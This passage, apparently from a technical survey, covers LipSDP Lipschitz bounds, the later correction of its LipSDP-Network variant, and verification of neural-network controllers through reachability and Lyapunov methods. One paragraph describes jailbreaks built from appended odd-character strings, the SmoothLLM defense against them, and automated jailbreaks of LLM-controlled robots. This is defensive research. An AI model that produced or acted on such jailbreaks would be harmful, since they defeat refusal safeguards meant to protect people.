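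LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use the coupling, so they remain valid, as do the comparisons with rival methods and the 50,000-neuron timings. The claim that LipSDP-Network was the most accurate variant does not hold. The original paper supported it with experiments in which the variant's bounds nearly coincided with a norm that was supposed to be a lower bound. Those experiments couldn't have revealed the problem, because the identity function satisfies even the false constraints, and so LipSDP-Network never goes below that norm, which is 0 in the tanh network.

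Fazlyab and colleagues later amended the paper to drop LipSDP-Network. The new version keeps the coupling only for a narrower problem, in which one of the two inputs is fixed in advance and the bound applies to changes from that input. There the coupling can link neurons within a single run of the network, as in DeepSDP. They left for future work whether it tightens the bound enough to justify the extra multipliers. The instructions for the code that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) released still describe LipSDP-Network as the most accurate variant and don't mention the error. On the example given there, LipSDP-Network and LipSDP-Neuron both return 36.482.

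### Training networks to meet a bound

The Stuttgart paper was mainly about using the valid part of LipSDP during training, and the counterexample took up less than a page. With the multipliers held fixed, the LipSDP condition can be rearranged into a matrix inequality that is linear in the network's weights. Pauli and colleagues alternate between ordinary training, which reduces the network's errors, and a semidefinite program, which adjusts a copy of the weights to satisfy the inequality. A penalty pulls the two sets of weights together. The user can either ask for a low Lipschitz bound or impose a particular one.

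They tried this on MNIST with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, after shrinking the images to 14 by 14 pixels. The Lipschitz bound fell from 96.6 to 8.74, while accuracy fell only from 96.65 to 96.45 percent. Penalizing large weights gave a similar bound of 9.49, but accuracy fell to 90.58 percent. However, training with LipSDP took 43 minutes instead of one, even on this very small network.

Other researchers got rid of the semidefinite program by designing layers that satisfy the bound automatically. Alexandre Araujo and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that computes

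g(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ φ(Wᵀx + b),

where φ is the activation function and T a diagonal matrix with entries tᵢ. Each tᵢ can be, for example, the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW, which is enough to make T − WᵀW positive semidefinite. Expanding the square then gives

‖Δg‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4 Σ Δyᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δyᵢ)/tᵢ ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The sum contains the same constraints as LipSDP, with 1/tᵢ as the multipliers. The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any W, so ordinary gradient descent can train W without constraints. In the same year, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester similarly parameterized whole networks so that any values of the free parameters yield weights that satisfy the LipSDP condition for a chosen L. Syed and Hu list both papers among the work that LipSDP helped make possible.

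Fazlyab returned to the subject at Johns Hopkins. In 2023 he, Taha Entesari, Aniket Roy and Rama Chellappa published a training method that widens the margin between scores while holding down the Lipschitz constant, so that it works on both halves of the fraction m/(√2·L). They needed a bound cheap enough to recompute throughout training. Their solution was to write the activation function as φ(a) = ½a + ½ψ(a), where the slopes of ψ lie between −1 and 1. For one hidden layer with weight matrices W₀ and W₁, this gives

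L ≤ ½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖‖W₀‖.

In the tanh example, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, so the formula matches LipSDP-Neuron without any optimization. It can be looser than LipSDP, but never looser than the product of norms. The paper tests the method on image datasets up to Tiny ImageNet, well beyond what Pauli and colleagues could train. Morari had no part in this paper, the Stuttgart work or the new layer designs.

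### Larger networks

Three of LipSDP's original co-authors, Robey, Hassani and Pappas, worked on making it faster. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits its large matrix inequality into smaller ones, using the technique that Xue, Lindemann and Alur also applied to DeepSDP. The split doesn't change the bound. In tests on random networks with up to 50 layers of up to 50 neurons, the split version was much faster than the original above 20 layers but often no faster below 10.

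Their paper also reused the false coupling. A parameter τ controls how many pairs of neurons are coupled, and the paper reports that raising it improves the estimate by at least a factor of ten. Xue and colleagues later added a footnote saying they learned of the Stuttgart counterexample after publication and that, in general, only τ = 0 (no coupling) certifies the constant. The speedup is therefore real, but the tighter estimates from coupling are not certified bounds.

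Any multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality give a valid bound, so newer methods don't search for the best ones, and a formula can supply reasonable ones. *ECLipsE* (2024), by Xu and Sivaranjani, breaks the problem into steps the size of one layer. One version solves a small semidefinite program at each step, and a faster version uses a formula instead. Syed and Hu tried several other formulas. The best of them lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64 on a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, and from 18.79 to 17.32 on a small MNIST network. The best formula varied by network, so they recommend computing all of them and keeping the smallest result. Their experiments don't include LipSDP, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by using formulas.

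Another approach keeps the semidefinite program but solves it differently. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang et al., 2024) turns it into an eigenvalue problem, which needs less memory, and applies this method to large networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

Syed and Hu, whose largest test networks had 16,000 hidden neurons, call extending LipSDP to very large networks an open research question. In 2026, Luo and colleagues credited LipSDP with stronger guarantees than most alternatives but still classed it among the computationally demanding methods. Faster solvers wouldn't be enough for language models, because LipSDP was designed for fully connected networks. Language models rely on attention, in which the input determines how strongly different parts of the text influence one another. In 2021, Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios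 and Andriy Mnih proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. A finite bound therefore requires either a restricted range of inputs or a different form of attention.

### Robey's later work on robustness

Robey later worked on language models, but with other tools. In 2023 he, Eric Wong, Hassani and Pappas introduced SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it is trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks append a string of odd characters to a harmful request, and these strings tend to stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns a response that agrees with the majority. The paper derives a probability that the defense succeeds, assuming that changing a certain number of characters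 disables the attack. It uses no Lipschitz bounds, quadratic constraints or semidefinite programs. The method is based on randomized smoothing, a separate approach to robustness that takes the majority vote of a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an input. Robey, Hassani and Pappas also helped develop automated jailbreaks, including a 2024 attack on robots controlled by language models. This research is connected to LipSDP only by the people involved and their interest in worst-case inputs, and Morari did not co-author it.

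## Verifying neural networks that control physical systems

A controller's output changes the state of the system, and the new state is the controller's next input. Bounding the network's output for a single step is therefore not enough, because small errors can build up as the loop repeats. For Morari and his co-authors, the natural example was a network that replaces model predictive control (MPC).

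Michael Hertneck and colleagues explained in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) that MPC's repeated optimization can become intractable when there are many variables or the controller has to act very often. A controller may have hours to finish the computation in an oil refinery but only milliseconds in a robot.

### Replacing MPC with a network

For a linear system with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, engineers can in principle solve the control problem in advance for every state. The solution divides the states into polytopes, each with its own linear rule for choosing the action. With q constraints there can be up to 2^q polytopes, so this works only for small systems. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, and a few neurons can produce many pieces.

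*Approximating Explicit Model Predictive Control Using Constrained Neural Networks* (2018), by Steven Chen (not Shaoru Chen), Saulnier, Pappas, Morari and colleagues, used this fact. On a system with two states, a network with 16 neurons came close to the exact solution, which had 439 polytopes. On a system with four states, the network's cost over 1,000 starting states was on average 1.7 percent from the optimum, and 10.5 percent at worst. The group trained these networks by reinforcement learning, whereas most later work trains the network to copy MPC's solutions.

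A network trained either way can violate constraints that MPC would respect. Steven Chen and colleagues prevented this by replacing each action the network proposed with the closest action that respects the actuator limits and keeps the next state in a control invariant set. From any state in such a set, some sequence of permitted actions satisfies the constraints forever. But the set is hard to compute, and they acknowledged that their controller was not guaranteed to be stable.

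In *Large Scale Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks and Primal Active Sets* (2019), Steven Chen, Wang and colleagues, again including Morari, guaranteed both constraint satisfaction and stability by keeping the solver. The network only provides an initial plan, which the solver improves until it satisfies the constraints and is close enough to optimal to ensure stability. This worked on problems with thousands of variables and took half as long as the best alternative they tested. The network doesn't need to be verified, but the controller must run the solver at every step.

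### An invariant set from DeepSDP

To remove the solver entirely, someone has to prove that the network is safe on its own. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas tried this with DeepSDP on the system

next x₁ = 1.2(x₁ + x₂) + u,
next x₂ = 1.2x₂ + 0.5u,

where u is the action. Without control, x₂ grows by 20 percent at every step. The limits were 5 on the size of each state and 1 on the size of the action. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, on MPC's answers at 6,284 random states.

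They then looked for a positive invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. They tested boxes in which neither state variable exceeds r in absolute value. DeepSDP bounds the states that the system can reach in one step from the box, and if that bound lies inside the box, the box is invariant. The largest box they could verify had r = 0.65.

No controller could have done much better with a square box, even though this is far below the limit of 5. At the corner x₁ = x₂ = r, even the strongest permitted action leaves the next x₁ at 2.4r − 1, which is greater than r unless r ≤ 0.714. DeepSDP therefore reached 91 percent of the largest possible r, and a larger invariant set would need a different shape.

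### Reach-SDP

An invariant set shows that the system stays safe forever, but not that it gets anywhere. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, with Morari as a co-author, bounded the reachable set (all the states the system can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states). The aim was to prove that a system reaches a goal region by a deadline and avoids forbidden states on the way. They considered linear systems of the form

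x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c,

where A, B and c are known and can change over time.

Real actuators have limits, so the network's output π has to be clipped to a range from u_min to u_max. Two extra ReLU layers do this exactly:

v = max(π − u_min, 0) + u_min,
u = u_max − max(u_max − v, 0).

With limits of −1 and 1, for example, the first line leaves an output of 1.7 unchanged and the second reduces it to 1. The quadratic constraints for ReLU cover both layers, so clipping requires no new theory. DeepSDP's invariant-set test used the same construction.

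The matrix inequality also comes from DeepSDP, except that the output matrix describes the next state instead of the network's output. The solver finds a set guaranteed to contain every state reachable after one step. That set becomes the input set for the second step, and so on. Each step requires solving one SDP if the sets are ellipsoids, or one per face if they are polytopes.

Looseness accumulates because each step starts from a set that is already too large. This would happen even if the network's relaxation were exact. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step, and the analyst encloses each reachable set in an upright square. A square turned by 45 degrees fits only into an upright square √2 times as wide. After six steps the bound is eight times too wide, although the true set hasn't grown. Octagonal bounds with upright and diagonal faces would avoid the problem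 in this example, because they can fit the rotated square exactly.

Hu and colleagues ran their first experiment on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control input. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons on 2,420 samples from MPC. The point started at a position between 2.5 and 3, with a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. They used Reach-SDP to prove that within six steps both would be within 0.25 of zero, and that the velocity would never go below its limit of −1. The proof took 48 SDPs, one for each face of an eight-sided polytope at each step.

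The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor with six states, three for position and three for velocity. The network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and was trained on 4,531 samples. Choosing good faces for a polytope is hard in six dimensions, so Hu and colleagues switched to ellipsoids. The quadrotor started near position 4.7 on one axis, moving at about 0.95 toward a limit of 5. Reach-SDP proved that it would stay below the limit and be in the goal region after one second, or ten steps.

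Hu and colleagues made a nonlinear quadrotor model linear by treating the thrust and the tangents of the pitch and roll angles as the control inputs. This works because the nonlinearity in their model affects only the inputs. They left other nonlinear dynamics to future work.

### A faster version with linear programming

Michael Everett, Golnaz Habibi and Jonathan How at MIT replaced the SDPs with linear programs in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021). Their method, Reach-LP, uses linear bound propagation to bound the action above and below by linear functions of the state. Substituting these into the dynamics gives linear bounds on the next state, which a linear program can maximize over the current set.

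An analysis that keeps the action as a function of the state can give tighter bounds. Suppose the next state is x + u, the controller applies u = −x/2, and x lies between −1 and 1. The next state is then x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An analysis that used only the action's range, which is also −0.5 to 0.5, would bound the next state between −1.5 and 1.5.

The table compares the methods on a double integrator controlled by a network with two layers of five neurons. The error is the area of the bound divided by the area of a box around simulated states, minus one. In the partitioned versions, Everett and colleagues divided the starting set into 16 pieces and analyzed each separately.

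| Method | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 347.14 | 19.35 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-LP, partitioned | 9.87 | 19.87 |

Without partitioning, Reach-LP was about 30 times faster than Reach-SDP, but its bounds were four times looser. In a test with a goal region and a forbidden region, it was the only one of the four methods that failed to verify the property. Partitioning helped Reach-LP in the same way that branching helps α,β-CROWN. Partitioned Reach-LP was faster and had less error than unpartitioned Reach-SDP, and it nearly matched the error of partitioned Reach-SDP in a thirty-fifth of the time.

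The errors for Reach-SDP look much worse than in Hu and colleagues' own experiment, probably in part because Everett and colleagues compared rectangles rather than octagons.

Partitioning also takes much more computation as states are added. A grid with four cells along each axis has 16 cells in two dimensions and 4,096 in six. Reach-LP handles actuator limits less well. For each bound it applies only one of the two limits, and it stops with an error if the other is exceeded, which didn't happen in the reported tests.

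Reach-LP was also faster than Reach-SDP, taking less than 0.75 seconds on a network with ten hidden layers, compared with more than 800 seconds. It also handles bounded noise in the sensors and the dynamics, and with that noise included, it bounded the states of a six-state quadrotor over 12 steps in 4.89 seconds. Everett and colleagues still listed nonlinear systems, uncertainty in A and B, and the accumulation of error as open problems.

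### Proving stability with Lyapunov functions

Reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps. To prove that a system settles at its target, control theorists look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. In their 2021 tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues choose V(x) = xᵀPx, with the target at x = 0, and require

V(next x) ≤ ρV(x)

for some ρ below 1 and every x in a region around the target. An SDP can search for the matrix P and the multipliers together. If it succeeds, the system converges from any state in the largest ellipsoid V(x) ≤ c that fits inside the region, and that ellipsoid is also a positive invariant set.

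He Yin, Peter Seiler and Murat Arcak developed a similar stability analysis in parallel, also in 2020, using quadratic constraints that hold only near the target. For tanh, the ratio of output to input lies between 0 and 1 over all inputs, but between 0.76 and 1 for inputs of size at most 1. The narrower range is crucial when the system is unstable without control. A ratio of 0 means that a neuron outputs 0 whatever its input, so a proof of stability that allows this ratio would also have to cover a controller that does nothing, which cannot stabilize such a system.

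Yin, Seiler and Arcak also used integral quadratic constraints to describe uncertainty in the physical system, so their certificates can cover a range of possible dynamics. With Ming Jin, they later built the stability condition into the training of networks that imitate an expert controller. Morari was not involved in either paper.

Shaoru Chen, working with Fazlyab, Morari, Pappas and Preciado, found Lyapunov functions without the SDP relaxation in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020). Their method alternates between a learner, which proposes a function that decreases at a finite set of sampled states, and a verifier, which searches all states for one where it doesn't. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the samples and proposes a new function.

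A system with one state shows how this works. Let the next state be x + u, with the network

u = 3 ReLU(−x) − 1.25 ReLU(x).

A positive state x moves to −x/4, and a negative state x moves to −2x. Any two steps halve the state, so the system is stable. But x² isn't a Lyapunov function, because it rises from 1 to 4 when the state moves from −1 to 2. So let V(x) be x² for positive states and px² for negative ones, with p unknown.

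Suppose the learner starts with the range from 0 to 40 and proposes the midpoint, p = 20. The verifier finds the counterexample x = 4, which moves to −1 and raises V from 16 to 20. V falls there only if p is less than 16, so the learner next proposes the new midpoint, p = 8. V now halves at every step, so the verifier finds no counterexample, which proves that the system is stable.

Any p between 4 and 16 would have worked. Counterexamples never exclude a value that works, and each one removes at least half of the remaining range, so the search has to end. Shaoru Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for many unknowns. If the Lyapunov functions of the chosen form fill a region with some volume, the method finds one after finitely many rounds.

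Their verifier solves a mixed-integer program, so, like other exact methods, it may be too slow for large networks. Morari had worked on this kind of verification two decades earlier, when he and Alberto Bemporad published *Verification of hybrid systems via mathematical programming* (1999). That paper is about systems that switch between different dynamics, much as a ReLU network switches between linear pieces.

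In 2021 the same five authors extended the method to nonlinear systems. They approximated the dynamics with a ReLU network and searched for a Lyapunov function that decreases for any approximation error within a known bound. The resulting proof is valid only if that bound is correct.

### Later work on safe control

Fazlyab continued to work on reachability at Johns Hopkins. In 2023 he, Taha Entesari and Sina Sharifi published ReachLipBnB, a direct continuation of LipSDP. It uses convex optimization to compute Lipschitz bounds in chosen directions, then applies branch and bound to tighten the reachable set. The same year, Fazlyab, Shaoru Chen and Preciado studied how to reduce the looseness in bounds that accumulates over time steps by analyzing several steps as one deep network. They proved that this gives tighter bounds than going step by step for a broad class of verifiers, not only SDPs.

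In 2024 Shaoru Chen, Fazlyab and Lekan Molu also reused the idea of a learner and verifier, applying it to neural barrier functions, whose values separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. They train a network in the usual way, then adjust only its last layer using counterexamples from a verifier. Because the conditions on that layer are convex, the adjustment finds a valid barrier function in finitely many rounds if one exists. The method needs a certificate but doesn't depend on SDPs.

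Morari did not co-write these papers, but he worked with Shaoru Chen, Preciado and Nikolai Matni on robust MPC. Their methods plan a feedback policy that satisfies the constraints for every disturbance and every error in the model's matrices A and B within given bounds. This addresses a weakness of Reach-SDP, which assumes the model is exact. However, the methods involve no neural network and don't use the SDP relaxation.

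Robust MPC can also make imitation safer. Hertneck and colleagues designed an MPC controller that tolerates any error in its action up to a limit ε, then trained a network and tested on samples whether its error stayed below ε. The result is a statistical guarantee. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replaced the test with a deterministic condition. Suppose the network's error at each training point is at most ε_D, and let L_MPC and L_NN be Lipschitz constants of the MPC controller and the network. The error then stays below ε wherever there is a training point within a distance of

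(ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

This works for nonlinear systems and networks of any size, but it can require an enormous amount of data. With ε = 0.1, ε_D = 0.02, Lipschitz constants of 5, and each state between −1 and 1, the distance is 0.008, so each axis needs 125 training points. The total is 15,625 points for two states and about 244 million for four.

The condition also requires the training point to lie in the same smooth piece of the MPC controller as the state, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense data alone doesn't ensure this. They suggest finite differences as one way to bound L_MPC, but an estimate from samples can be too low. LipSDP could provide L_NN, but any valid bound would work.

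Hu moved furthest from SDPs. At Princeton he worked with Jaime Fisac on safety filters, which monitor a controller while it runs and override it when its next action could make a later failure unavoidable. The controller can be a network of any size because the guarantee depends on the filter and the model of the world it uses. Steven Chen, Morari and their co-authors had used a simple filter of this kind in 2018, which projected each action to keep the next state in a control invariant set.

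Hu's filters also have to deal with people, who are much harder to model than quadrotors. In 2023 he, Fisac and others designed a filter for a car that is still learning what another driver intends. The filter accounts for how the car's uncertainty will change as the car observes more. The problem was too large for exact reachability analysis, so they trained the safety policy by reinforcement learning against a simulated adversary, which doesn't provide a certificate that the policy is safe.
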